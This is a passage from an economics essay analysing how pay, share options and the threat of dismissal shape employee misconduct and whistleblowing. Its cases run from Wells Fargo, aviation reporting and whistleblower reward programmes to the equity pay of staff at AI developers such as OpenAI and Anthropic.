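| Dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct per quarter | 447 in late 2013 | 162 in early 2016 |

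The fall in dismissals is weak evidence of better conduct, because the bank had paused its monitoring and then resumed it with a very high threshold. The share of accounts with money in them is a better measure, although simulated funding could inflate it. Suspected cases of simulated funding also fell steadily after the third quarter of 2013. Lower targets probably helped, but the bank also increased training and faced press attention and lawsuits, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from lower targets.

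The Wells Fargo case shows that the threat of dismissal can lead to misconduct when an employer dismisses staff for missing targets. It does not show the effect of high pay, because the investigations do not compare branch salaries with what staff could have earned elsewhere. The condition implies, however, that branch staff would have had more reason to cheat if the bank had paid them more and kept the same targets.

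### Executives who are paid for results

Executives can falsify results too, and they usually have more to gain. The bank told investors how many products it sold per household and presented growth in that number as proof of its success. The Department of Justice found that this growth affected the pay of some executives, including the head of the Community Bank. In 2013 the number rose by 0.11, of which 0.04 came from an extra product the bank had started counting and the rest from products that customers had not used for at least a year. In its next annual filing, the bank claimed record sales per household without mentioning the change in what it counted. In 2015 it told the stock market regulator that the measure counted products customers "used", although staff later found that as many as a tenth had been inactive for a year.

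These executives had a great deal to lose. After the scandal, the directors cancelled about $66 million of share awards and options held by the division's former head, and they took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior leaders in all. The simple theory predicts that the prospect of such losses would make executives careful, but telling the truth would have cost them money too, because the value of their shares depended partly on the figures investors saw. Once the false sales had built up, concealing them could protect the executives' wealth for as long as nobody found out.

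Share options can weaken deterrence further. An option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it pays off if the share price rises above that level, and its value can never fall below zero. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100, and false accounts would have a 40% chance of being discovered. The share price would rise to 120 if they stayed hidden and fall to 60 if they were discovered.

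| What the executive holds | Change in value if the fraud stays hidden | Change in value if it comes to light | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share | Up 20 | Down 40 | Down 4 |
| An option to buy at 100 | Up 20 | None | Up 12 |
| An option to buy at 50 | Up 20 | Down 40 | Down 4 |

On average, the executive with a share loses from the fraud, while the one with an option to buy at 100 gains, because that option has no value to lose. An option to buy at 50 is already worth 50, so it deters fraud as well as a share does. Deterrence therefore depends on how much value an executive's options would lose in a collapse, which cannot be worked out from the number of options alone.

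The table also applies only if the executive holds the shares or options until the fraud is revealed. An executive who can sell at 120 before that happens profits from the fraud with either, unless the company can claw the money back.

It would be hard to tell whether stock options lead to false accounts by comparing companies that grant many options with companies that grant few. Fast-growing companies may grant more options and may also be more tempted to exaggerate because investors expect so much of them, so options and false accounts could be linked even if options had no effect on conduct. Companies with strong auditors may also be more willing to grant options, which could hide a real effect.

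### Mistakes that employees hide

Hiding an honest mistake is misconduct, even though the mistake itself is not. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and no harm is obvious. If the nurse reports it, the hospital dismisses the nurse with probability r. If the nurse says nothing, there is a probability p that someone finds out and the hospital dismisses the nurse for concealment. Leaving conscience aside, silence is worth (r − p) × L to the nurse, where L is the loss from dismissal.

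If r is 0.30, p is 0.10 and the job is worth 300, the nurse gains 60 on average by keeping quiet. If the job is worth 600, the nurse gains 120. A better-paid employee therefore has more reason to hide an honest mistake. If the hospital promises not to dismiss anyone who reports promptly, r falls to zero and the nurse loses 30 on average by keeping quiet in the first case and 60 in the second, so high pay encourages the nurse to report.

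To get employees to report their own mistakes, an employer has to make reporting safer than staying silent. If a hidden mistake has a 10% chance of being detected, the employer can dismiss fewer than one in ten of those who report. If the chance is 1%, it can dismiss fewer than one in a hundred, so in practice it has to promise not to dismiss any of them. Better detection, such as regular checks of patients' records, would allow the hospital to be stricter with those who report.

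Fear also distorts the figures that managers use. Suppose one ward's staff make 20 mistakes a year and report 80 per cent of them, while another's make 40 and report 20 per cent. The first ward records 16 mistakes and the second 8, so the safer ward looks twice as dangerous. If the hospital criticises the first ward's manager for the higher number, staff there will learn to report less. Wells Fargo's leaders made a similar error when they treated a low rate of dismissals as a sign of honesty. The bank's internal auditors rated the division's culture "Strong" in 2013. Independent checks on a random sample of cases would give a better estimate, because they do not depend on staff being willing to report.

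### Limited immunity for pilots

US aviation tries to address this problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of incidents and unsafe conditions from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for punishing pilots. NASA removes names before it shares the information, and the FAA's own rules bar it from using the reports to penalise the people who sent them, except in cases of crime or accident.

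A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it can also avoid a fine or the suspension of a licence, even if the FAA learns of the breach from another source. The immunity is limited in several ways:

- The breach must have been inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or have shown that the pilot was unfit or unqualified to fly.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in breach of its rules in the previous five years.
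- The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the breach, or of learning about it.

The pilot avoids the penalty, but the FAA can still record the breach, and a second breach within five years would not qualify for the same exemption.

Protecting people who report their mistakes may make them less careful, but the limits on that protection reduce this risk. A pilot who deliberately ignores an altitude limit to save time can still be penalized after reporting it, and someone who is repeatedly careless eventually loses protection. Pilots also have a reason to be careful because they are on board, but this does not apply to a nurse or an engineer whose mistakes endanger other people.

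The objection is stronger where intent is hard to prove. A pilot who skipped a checklist to save time may say that he forgot it. Suppose the chance of detecting a deliberate breach is 0.10, the value of the post is 300 and offenders keep their gains. The threat of dismissal then deters breaches with gains of up to 30. If a fifth of the offenders who are caught pass off their breach as a mistake, the chance of punishment falls to 0.08 and the limit falls to 24. But protected reports may make deliberate breaches easier to detect, for example when a co-pilot describes what happened on the same flight. If they raised the chance of detection to 0.15, the limit would rise to 36, even if a fifth of those caught still escaped punishment.

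An employer who copies the scheme therefore needs evidence of intent that does not come from the person who made the mistake. Automatic records can show that someone turned off an alarm, and similar "mistakes" are suspicious if they always save the same employee time. The promise also has to cover what employees most fear. Immunity for errors would not have helped a Wells Fargo banker who opened accounts without permission, because that was deliberate. Such a banker needed to be able to report a missed target without losing the job.

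## Whether well-paid employees report wrongdoing by others

High pay gives employees a reason to behave well, but it can also discourage them from reporting colleagues who don't. Some employers dismiss people who report wrongdoing, and well-paid employees have more to lose from dismissal. High pay can therefore reduce reports from colleagues, which are one of the main ways of detecting misconduct.

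### The condition for reporting

Suppose an employee has seen a colleague or a manager break the rules. Let a stand for what speaking up is worth to the employee, which may include a clear conscience, a reward or protection from blame later on. Let r be the chance that the employer retaliates by dismissing the employee, and let L be the value of the post. The employee speaks up only if

a > r × L.

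If speaking up is worth 30 and r is 0.20, an employee with 100 at stake reports the offence, because the average loss from reporting is 20. An employee with 300 at stake faces an average loss of 60 and stays silent. As with their own mistakes, employees with more valuable jobs have more reason to stay silent whenever speaking up is riskier than silence.

The premium that deters misconduct therefore also deters reports of it. Suppose 100 employees each have one opportunity to break a rule, with gains that range evenly from 0 to 50. One colleague witnesses each offence, and three in ten reports lead to the offender's dismissal. The value witnesses place on speaking up ranges from 0 to 120, and r is 0.20. Offenders keep their gains, so the threat of dismissal deters offences with gains of up to p × L.

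| Value of the post | Witnesses who report | Detection probability | Largest gain deterred | Offences | Offenders dismissed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 0.25 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 67% | 0.20 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 300 | 50% | 0.15 | 45 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 33% | 0.10 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 500 | 17% | 0.05 | 25 | 50 | 2.5 |

Raising the value of the post from 100 to 300 cuts offences from 50 to 10, even though offenders are less likely to be caught. Above 300, offences rise again because so many witnesses stay silent. At 500, offences are back to 50, but the employer dismisses only two or three people, compared with twelve or thirteen at 100. A count of dismissals would therefore be as misleading as it was at Wells Fargo.

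The turning point depends on the invented figures, and audits would change it. If audits added 0.05 to the detection probability, a post worth 500 would deter every offence in the example, because auditors can detect misconduct that no witness reports. The example also assumes that the same employer punishes both offenders and the witnesses who report them. This can happen when head office wants to stop the misconduct but the witness's own manager ordered it or profits from it.

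### When losing a job costs less

Higher unemployment benefit reduces what employees lose if they are dismissed, while leaving the job itself largely unchanged. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in benefit, employees filed more complaints with the regulator about workplace safety. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely because they had poor relations with employees, weak internal controls and little monitoring.

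Worse conduct could also explain the increase in violations, since generous unemployment benefits weaken discipline in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, but it would not readily explain why complaints rose most where employees had most reason to fear retaliation. The result supports the reporting condition, although it concerns the outside option rather than pay. If a smaller loss from dismissal leads to more complaints, a larger job premium should lead to fewer, but Heese and Pérez-Cavazos did not test this.

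### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who set off the scandal. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

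Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The employees' share is small given that they have the best information, since hardly any fraud can take place without several of them knowing.

Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many others hid their identity (the paper gives the share as 45 per cent in one place and 37 per cent in another). In 29 per cent of the named cases, the employee also sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether those employees lost their jobs for speaking up or spoke up in revenge for losing them.

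Outside auditors face a similar conflict, because they depend on fees from the companies they check. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Journalists did better, since a newspaper gains from exposing somebody else's fraud. Within a year, 18 per cent of the journalists who broke such a story had been promoted, compared with 10 per cent of similar colleagues, although only 17 journalists had broken one.

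Reporting everyday wrongdoing seems to be less dangerous than exposing a major fraud. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, cites a 2011 survey in which 45 per cent of US workers had observed wrongdoing and 65 per cent of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22 per cent said they had experienced retaliation, while 46 per cent of those who kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as the reason. In a workforce of 100, about six people would say they had faced retaliation for reporting and about seven would say they had stayed silent for fear of it.

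### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) reviews the experience of 30 people chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. Their cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The ranges in the table allow for cases with unclear facts.

| What happened, or why the person spoke up | Share of the 30 cases |
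|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Unjustly lost the job | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Acted at least partly for money | 27% |

Retaliation often meant harassment rather than dismissal, so the top row overstates r, which the reporting condition defines as the chance of dismissal. An employee with 300 at stake who has a 0.25 chance of dismissal loses 75 on average by speaking up, compared with 180 if the chance is 0.60. Harassment also harms the employee, but that harm does not necessarily grow with salary.

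Money was a motive for eight of the 30, but only four had used a procedure that could have paid them a reward. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many silent witnesses a reward might persuade to report.

The sample is also unusual. It leaves out people who said nothing and people whose reports had no effect, and famous cases may involve more retaliation because retaliation makes a better story. However, *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, also reports that whistleblowing often leads to significant harm.

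About 80 per cent of the insiders in the 30 cases were executives or mid-level employees, and the typical whistleblower was doing well in a large organisation. Some people with good jobs evidently do report wrongdoing. But senior staff also see more wrongdoing, and without a comparison group of equally senior colleagues who stayed silent, we can't tell from these cases whether a good job makes reporting more or less likely.

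At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Such doubts reduce the value of reporting. If stopping the wrongdoing is worth 100 to an employee, but a report has only a 30 per cent chance of stopping it, then reporting is worth 30. An employer can therefore get more reports by investigating them properly, even if it cannot reduce retaliation.

### Share options and silence

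Share options discourage reporting more than an equally valuable increase in salary does. Suppose an employee has 250 at stake in future salary and r is 0.20, so that an employee who reports fraud loses 50 on average. If the employer adds 50 to the value of future salary, the average loss rises to 60. If the employer instead grants options worth 50 that would become worthless once the fraud was known, the average loss rises to 100, because the employee loses the options even if nobody retaliates. Even under a perfectly effective ban on retaliation, an employee with these options would lose 50 by reporting.

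Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. According to a legal commentary by Posner (2016), the study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011.

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of the company's stock |
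|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after it came to light | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without a whistleblower | 2.44% |

The last two rows fit the idea that stock options discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing. The second row, the average for all misreporting companies, should lie between them but doesn't, so the researchers probably used different samples for these figures.

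Other explanations are also possible. Companies that exaggerate their profits may be short of cash and so pay staff in options. A whistleblower may also end the misreporting before the company can grant more options. Call and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial because they could not observe why employees stayed silent. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence puzzling in several respects and recommends more research into employees' motives.

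Options may also lead employees to take part in misreporting themselves. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that increases in ordinary employees' options were associated with more earnings management, or making profits look better than they otherwise would. Companies did this by changing business decisions rather than accounting entries. The association was weaker where monitoring was more intense.

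Pay could also have the opposite effect. A conference paper, *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, sets out the argument that people paid in shares should want to stop a fraud before it grows large enough to ruin the company. As with executives' shares, this applies only to employees who expect the fraud to be discovered and cannot sell their shares before then.

### Wide pay gaps and outside job offers

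Employees who resent their company may be more willing to expose it. *Stakeholder treatment disparity and employee whistleblowing* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on US listed companies from 1992 to 2013 with two experiments. It found that employees were more likely to report their company to outsiders when the chief executive earned far more than they did. The effect was stronger when employees had more job opportunities elsewhere. Takeuchi, one of the researchers, said the main reason was employees' sense of unfairness (Lazarus, 2025, *Skyrocketing CEO pay can lead to huge corporate culture problems*).

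The finding about outside opportunities fits the reporting condition, because an employee who can easily find another job loses less if the employer retaliates. The pay gap itself affects reporting through loyalty rather than fear. Raising ordinary employees' pay while the chief executive's stays the same should reduce outside reports both by narrowing the gap and by giving employees more to lose.

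Companies with wide pay gaps may also commit more wrongdoing, which would give their staff more to report. The experiments reduce this problem, but their participants do not risk their careers.

Fewer reports to outsiders do not necessarily mean more concealment. A loyal employee may tell a manager first, and if the company fixes the problem, there may be no need to tell a regulator. Half of the famous whistleblowers on Beri and Baker's list first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported outside it. Managers presumably failed to resolve those cases, and employees whose internal reports succeeded would rarely become famous enough to be listed.

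### Rewards for reporting

A reward can make up for what an employee stands to lose. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects as a result of their information. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. If R is the reward and w is the chance of receiving it, an employee speaks up if

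a + wR > r × L.

Suppose an employee would lose $600,000 if dismissed, has a 30 per cent chance of being dismissed for reporting, and values speaking up at $30,000. The expected loss from dismissal is $180,000, or $150,000 after subtracting the value of speaking up. If the SEC would collect $10 million and pay the employee 20 per cent of it, the reward is $2 million, so the employee needs at least a 7.5 per cent chance of receiving it for reporting to be worthwhile.

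Most people who contact the SEC have a much lower chance than that. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. At those odds, a $2 million reward is worth less than $4,000 on average. But many tips contain nothing useful, and an employee with documents that prove a large fraud would have far better odds.

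Dyck and colleagues compared industries to test whether rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. The government pays for much of US healthcare, so healthcare employees can more often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. In the three reward cases that had been settled, whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Healthcare staff may also feel a stronger moral duty to speak up, but the difference remained when the researchers allowed for some other features of the industries. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, which suggests that rewards did not mainly attract people with poor cases.

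*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides stronger evidence because it uses appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentive to report. Whistleblowers then filed more lawsuits. The government investigated the lawsuits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Those shares should have fallen if the extra money had attracted mostly hopeless claims.

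One objection is that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government instead of letting their employer correct the problem. In an earlier draft, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first. But employees were less likely to report internally first at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Going straight to the government may have been sensible for these employees. They also found less damage to whistleblowers' careers than earlier research had suggested.

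Rewards may deter fraud as well as uncover it. According to Chicago Booth, research by Lee found that state versions of the False Claims Act reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent, and that the SEC's programme had a similar effect. If 100 in every 1,000 companies would otherwise commit fraud, about 93 still would. The SEC programme also strengthened protection against retaliation, so its effect may not be due to rewards alone. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd's survey of research on such programmes, describes the evidence as rather encouraging overall.

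### When a reward is too large

Very large rewards could reduce reporting if managers respond by telling their staff less. The McCombs School of Business's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Nan and Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it to a regulator. A larger reward makes a report more likely, and beyond a certain point the manager prefers to say nothing, so the worker can't report the defect or fix it.

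A simplified example shows why reporting can fall suddenly. Suppose the manager gains 20 if the worker fixes the defect and loses 100 if the worker reports it. If x is the chance of a report, telling the worker is worthwhile only if

20(1 − x) > 100x,

which means that x must be below one in six. If a moderate reward leads one worker in ten to report, 100 managers with defects tell their workers, and the result is 10 reports and 90 repairs. If a larger reward would lead one worker in five to report, the managers keep the defects to themselves, and there are no reports or repairs.

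The model is purely theoretical, so a regulator can't use it to work out how large a reward is too large. In Dey and colleagues' study, larger incentives led to more lawsuits, so the False Claims Act rewards were probably not too large. The model also applies only where staff learn about problems from their managers. A manager cannot hide a failed safety test from the engineer who ran it, though one who fears reports may stop commissioning such tests or divide the work so that nobody sees the whole result.

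### Less retaliation, rewards or anonymity

An employer or a government can encourage reporting by reducing retaliation, paying for reports or making reports anonymous. Suppose a witness values speaking up at $30,000 and has a 0.30 chance of being dismissed if the employer learns who reported. The table shows how much of each remedy, used alone, would be needed for the witness to report.

| Remedy | If the witness has $300,000 at stake | If the witness has $600,000 at stake |
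|---|---|---|
| Less retaliation | Chance of dismissal below 0.10 | Chance of dismissal below 0.05 |
| A reward | Worth more than $60,000 on average | Worth more than $150,000 on average |
| Anonymity | Less than a one in three chance of being identified | Less than a one in six chance of being identified |

All three remedies need to be stronger for better-paid staff. A programme that works for shop assistants may therefore fail for senior engineers.

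**Less retaliation.** Reducing retaliation removes the source of the conflict between deterrence and reporting. In the earlier example with a post worth 500, cutting r from 0.20 to 0.10 would raise the share of witnesses who report from 17 to 58 per cent and the detection probability from 0.05 to 0.175. High pay would then deter every offence. A legal ban on retaliation may achieve little in practice. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only when the penalties for breaking them were strong enough. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the US law passed after the Enron scandal, affected who exposed fraud.

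The evidence for rewards for reporting is better, and they can work even when an employer would retaliate. But if the reward is a share of a penalty, an employee may get nothing for reporting an unsafe shortcut that breaks only the company's own rules. Rewards could also attract false accusations, which would weaken deterrence if they got honest employees dismissed. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as investigators reject them. They add that a reward should always be smaller than the penalty, or a company and an employee could break the law together and share the profit.

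An anonymous channel costs little and protects witnesses without requiring them to prove retaliation in court. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, cites a 2025 survey of more than two million reports in which about 52 per cent of US reports were anonymous. It warns that anonymous reports make it harder to identify and correct misconduct. Some channels reduce this problem by letting investigators question the witness without learning their identity. Beri and Baker recommend letting whistleblowers submit tips through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform.

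Anonymity protects witnesses poorly in small teams. If only three people knew about a skipped test and one of them skipped it, the manager has just two people to suspect and would be right half the time by guessing at random. That risk is too high for either witness in the table. Of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two were later identified. A specialist in a small team would therefore need a reward, or a ban on retaliation with penalties large enough to deter the employer.

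## What staff at AI developers stand to lose and to gain

Leading AI developers pay their staff very well, and much of the pay is in shares. In theory, this gives staff an unusually strong reason to avoid misconduct. But the developers compete for the same people, so a dismissed employee may soon earn almost as much at a rival. The shares also give staff a financial interest in how fast their employer releases new systems.

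### Salaries and shares

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people. In *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, Fore (2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* for this figure and adds that salaries for many roles start above $200,000. Someone who received both amounts would get almost nine-tenths of their pay in shares. Before Google's stock market listing in the early 2000s, its average stock pay was about $250,000 in today's money.

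This average covers all of OpenAI's staff, not only researchers and engineers, and a few very large grants may have raised it. An investor told *Fortune* that research scientists at a late-stage start-up could receive grants of $2 million to $4 million, which would come to $0.5 million to $1 million a year if they vested over four years. OpenAI has also paid one-off bonuses to some researchers and engineers. *Calcalist*, an Israeli business newspaper, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some of these were several million dollars each.

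Anthropic prepared to list on the stock market in November 2026, at $83 a share. Holders of its share options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, when the company had about 5,300 employees, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Its filing for the listing does not show how much each person holds. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, but Reuters could not verify the estimate. Anthropic has also offered equity to non-technical staff. In 2024 it advertised an administrative job with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as a major part of the pay.

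The best-known offers are far larger. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, which is $62.5 million a year, or about 40 times OpenAI's average stock pay. The researcher had co-founded a start-up, and Sanders and Schneier note that technology firms now spend billions hiring the leading staff of start-ups without buying the companies. Part of such an offer may therefore be payment for a business rather than a job, and the offer is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer earns.

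### Vesting and the right to sell

A dismissed employee normally keeps vested shares and loses unvested ones. The first column of figures below comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* and the second from The Business Times.

| Paper gains on Anthropic's options | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $98.2 billion | $119 billion |
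| Already vested | $50.1 billion | $73 billion |
| Not yet vested | $48.1 billion | $46 billion |

The total rose by about $21 billion in three months, but the part that staff could lose by leaving fell slightly. Divided equally, the remaining $46 billion would come to about $8.7 million per employee. Actual holdings are very unequal. The options Anthropic granted its finance chief in 2024 were alone worth roughly $1 billion at the listing price.

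Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once the employee has met conditions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of these units require four years of service and depended on the stock market listing. At the end of June, $2.9 billion of their accounting cost related to work already done and $23.7 billion to work still to come. Holders of these units therefore still had about nine-tenths of them to earn, while holders of options had earned more than half of theirs. Early employees may be the richest people in the company but risk a smaller share of their wealth than colleagues who joined last year.

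Competition for staff can weaken the threat of forfeiture. Many share schemes begin with a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI employee stock pay hits record $1.5 million average* (2025), a brief newsletter item, reports that OpenAI is removing standard cliffs to secure staff. If so, recruits will own some shares sooner and forfeit less if dismissed in their first months.

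Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. In 2025 Anthropic bought back some shares from staff with at least two years' service, but each person could sell no more than 20 per cent of their holding and no more than $2 million worth, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported plans for another sale in February 2026. In April investors or the company paid about $4.66 billion for shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI's staff still had no public market for their shares in June 2026, when the company filed confidentially for a listing. It had not decided on the timing, according to Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026).

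Anthropic's employees can sell their shares only in stages after the company's listing. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that they may sell 10 per cent on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The law requires at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes further releases of insiders' shares that continue after the results for the second quarter of 2027.

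Limits on when employees can sell their shares do not increase what they lose if dismissed, but do stop them from selling just before bad news comes out. An engineer who learns that colleagues skipped a safety test cannot sell the next morning, and loses money if the public finds out and the share price falls before the next sale date. This risk gives employees a reason to oppose such a shortcut beforehand, but also a reason to keep it secret until the sale date if it has already happened.

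### How much a rival would replace

Competition between developers can raise a researcher's pay while keeping her job premium small, because the developers that bid for her would also make her good offers if she lost her job.

For example, three developers might be willing to pay a researcher up to $3 million, $2.9 million and $2.8 million a year. The first hires her for just over $2.9 million. If it dismisses her and the others don't care why, the second has to outbid only the third, so she earns just over $2.8 million. Her premium, the pay she loses if dismissed, is about $0.1 million a year. If the second and third developers valued her at only $1.5 million and $0.5 million, the first could hire her for just over $1.5 million, about half as much, but her premium would be about $1 million a year, ten times as much.

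Unvested shares can restore some of the threat. In an invented example, an engineer earns $1 million a year in salary, bonuses and new share grants, and has $3 million in unvested equity from earlier grants. A rival offers $0.9 million a year and replaces two-thirds of the unvested equity. Dismissal then costs the engineer $0.1 million in pay over the next year and $1 million in equity. With a detection probability of 5 per cent, the Becker–Stigler condition gives

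$1.1 million × 0.05/0.95 ≈ $58,000

as the largest gain that the threat deters, provided the employer recovers the gain from anyone it catches. The table varies the response of other employers.

| What happens after dismissal | Pay lost in the first year | Equity lost | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival pays $0.9 million and replaces all the equity | $0.1 million | None | $5,300 |
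| A rival pays $0.9 million and replaces two-thirds | $0.1 million | $1 million | $58,000 |
| A rival pays $0.9 million and replaces none | $0.1 million | $3 million | $163,000 |
| No rival hires the engineer, who finds a job at $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $3 million | $195,000 |

Over one year, how the rival treats the equity matters far more than the gap in pay. Over a longer period, exclusion from the industry becomes more serious. If the lower pay lasted five years, the figure in the last row would rise to about $342,000, before discounting for the delay. The engineer cannot know in advance which row will apply. With an 80 per cent chance of the second row and a 20 per cent chance of the last, the average one-year loss is $1.62 million and the limit is about $85,000.

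A fast-rising share price makes an employee's unvested equity harder to replace. Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the April 2026 sale price were worth about $3.2 million at the November listing price. An employee with these shares still unvested would lose $2.2 million by moving to a rival that matched only their April value. A recent recruit whose shares have hardly risen would lose much less. Two engineers with the same job and salary may therefore stand to lose very different amounts if dismissed, depending on when they joined.

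### A dismissal and a new job on the same day

On 14 January 2026 Barret Zoph lost one senior job in AI and gained another. He was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati wrote in a public post, quoted in Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*, that the company had "parted ways" with him. OpenAI announced that it was rehiring him.

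Thinking Machines and OpenAI disagreed about Zoph's conduct. According to Fortune (2026), Core Memory reported that Murati had told staff the reason for his departure was "unethical conduct". The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* adds that an unnamed source told Wired that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, wrote to her staff that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns and that Zoph had told Murati two days before his departure that he was thinking of leaving. Neither Zoph nor either company commented on the record to Fortune, and the allegations remain disputed.

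The case shows that a dismissal and a widely reported allegation need not delay a new job by even a day. By comparison, more than half of the financial advisers who left their firms after misconduct did not find another job in the industry within a year. The case is not evidence that OpenAI would hire someone it believed guilty of misconduct, because Simo said that the hiring had been under way for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably decided before the dismissal. Zoph was also better known than most engineers and had worked at OpenAI before, so his case may not be typical. Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, reports that he later left OpenAI, which has no clear bearing on the January dispute.

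Other moves confirm that the same few companies compete for the same people. Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher, went to OpenAI with Zoph. A third co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta the previous October, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*. For people in such demand, the upper rows of the table are more realistic than the last one, unless the misconduct is serious enough to worry every developer.

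### A stake in fast release

Suppose the engineer in the example also owns $5 million of vested shares and could skip a safety test so a new model comes out sooner. If the earlier release raises the share price by 2 per cent, the engineer gains $100,000.

The company cannot take back a rise in the price of shares that the engineer owns, so the condition for offenders who keep their gains applies. The threat of dismissal deters misconduct that would gain the engineer up to $55,000 if a rival would replace two-thirds of the unvested equity, or up to $185,000 if no rival would hire the engineer. The shortcut is worth taking in the first case but not in the second. To deter it in the first case without changing anything else, the company would have to raise the probability of detection from 5 to just over 9 per cent.

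A 2 per cent rise from one shortcut would add about $30 billion to Anthropic's value, based on the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that Mint gives with all potential shares included. Skipping a single test could hardly ever add that much, though releasing a major model several weeks early might. The calculation therefore applies better to managers who set release dates than to individual engineers, who are more likely to skip a test to save time or to please a manager.

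When one employee takes the shortcut, every employee who owns shares gains. A 2 per cent rise in the share price would have added at least $2.4 billion to the September gains on Anthropic's options. As with share options, a colleague who reported the shortcut could lose money even without retaliation. A colleague with $5 million in shares would lose 2 per cent, or $100,000, if the report delayed the release.

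Shares also give staff a reason to avoid disasters. An accident that halved the share price would cost the engineer $2.5 million. The early release would therefore lose the engineer money on average only if it added more than 4 percentage points to the chance of such an accident, because 4 per cent of $2.5 million is $100,000. And the share price falls only by what investors expect the accident to cost the company, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else.

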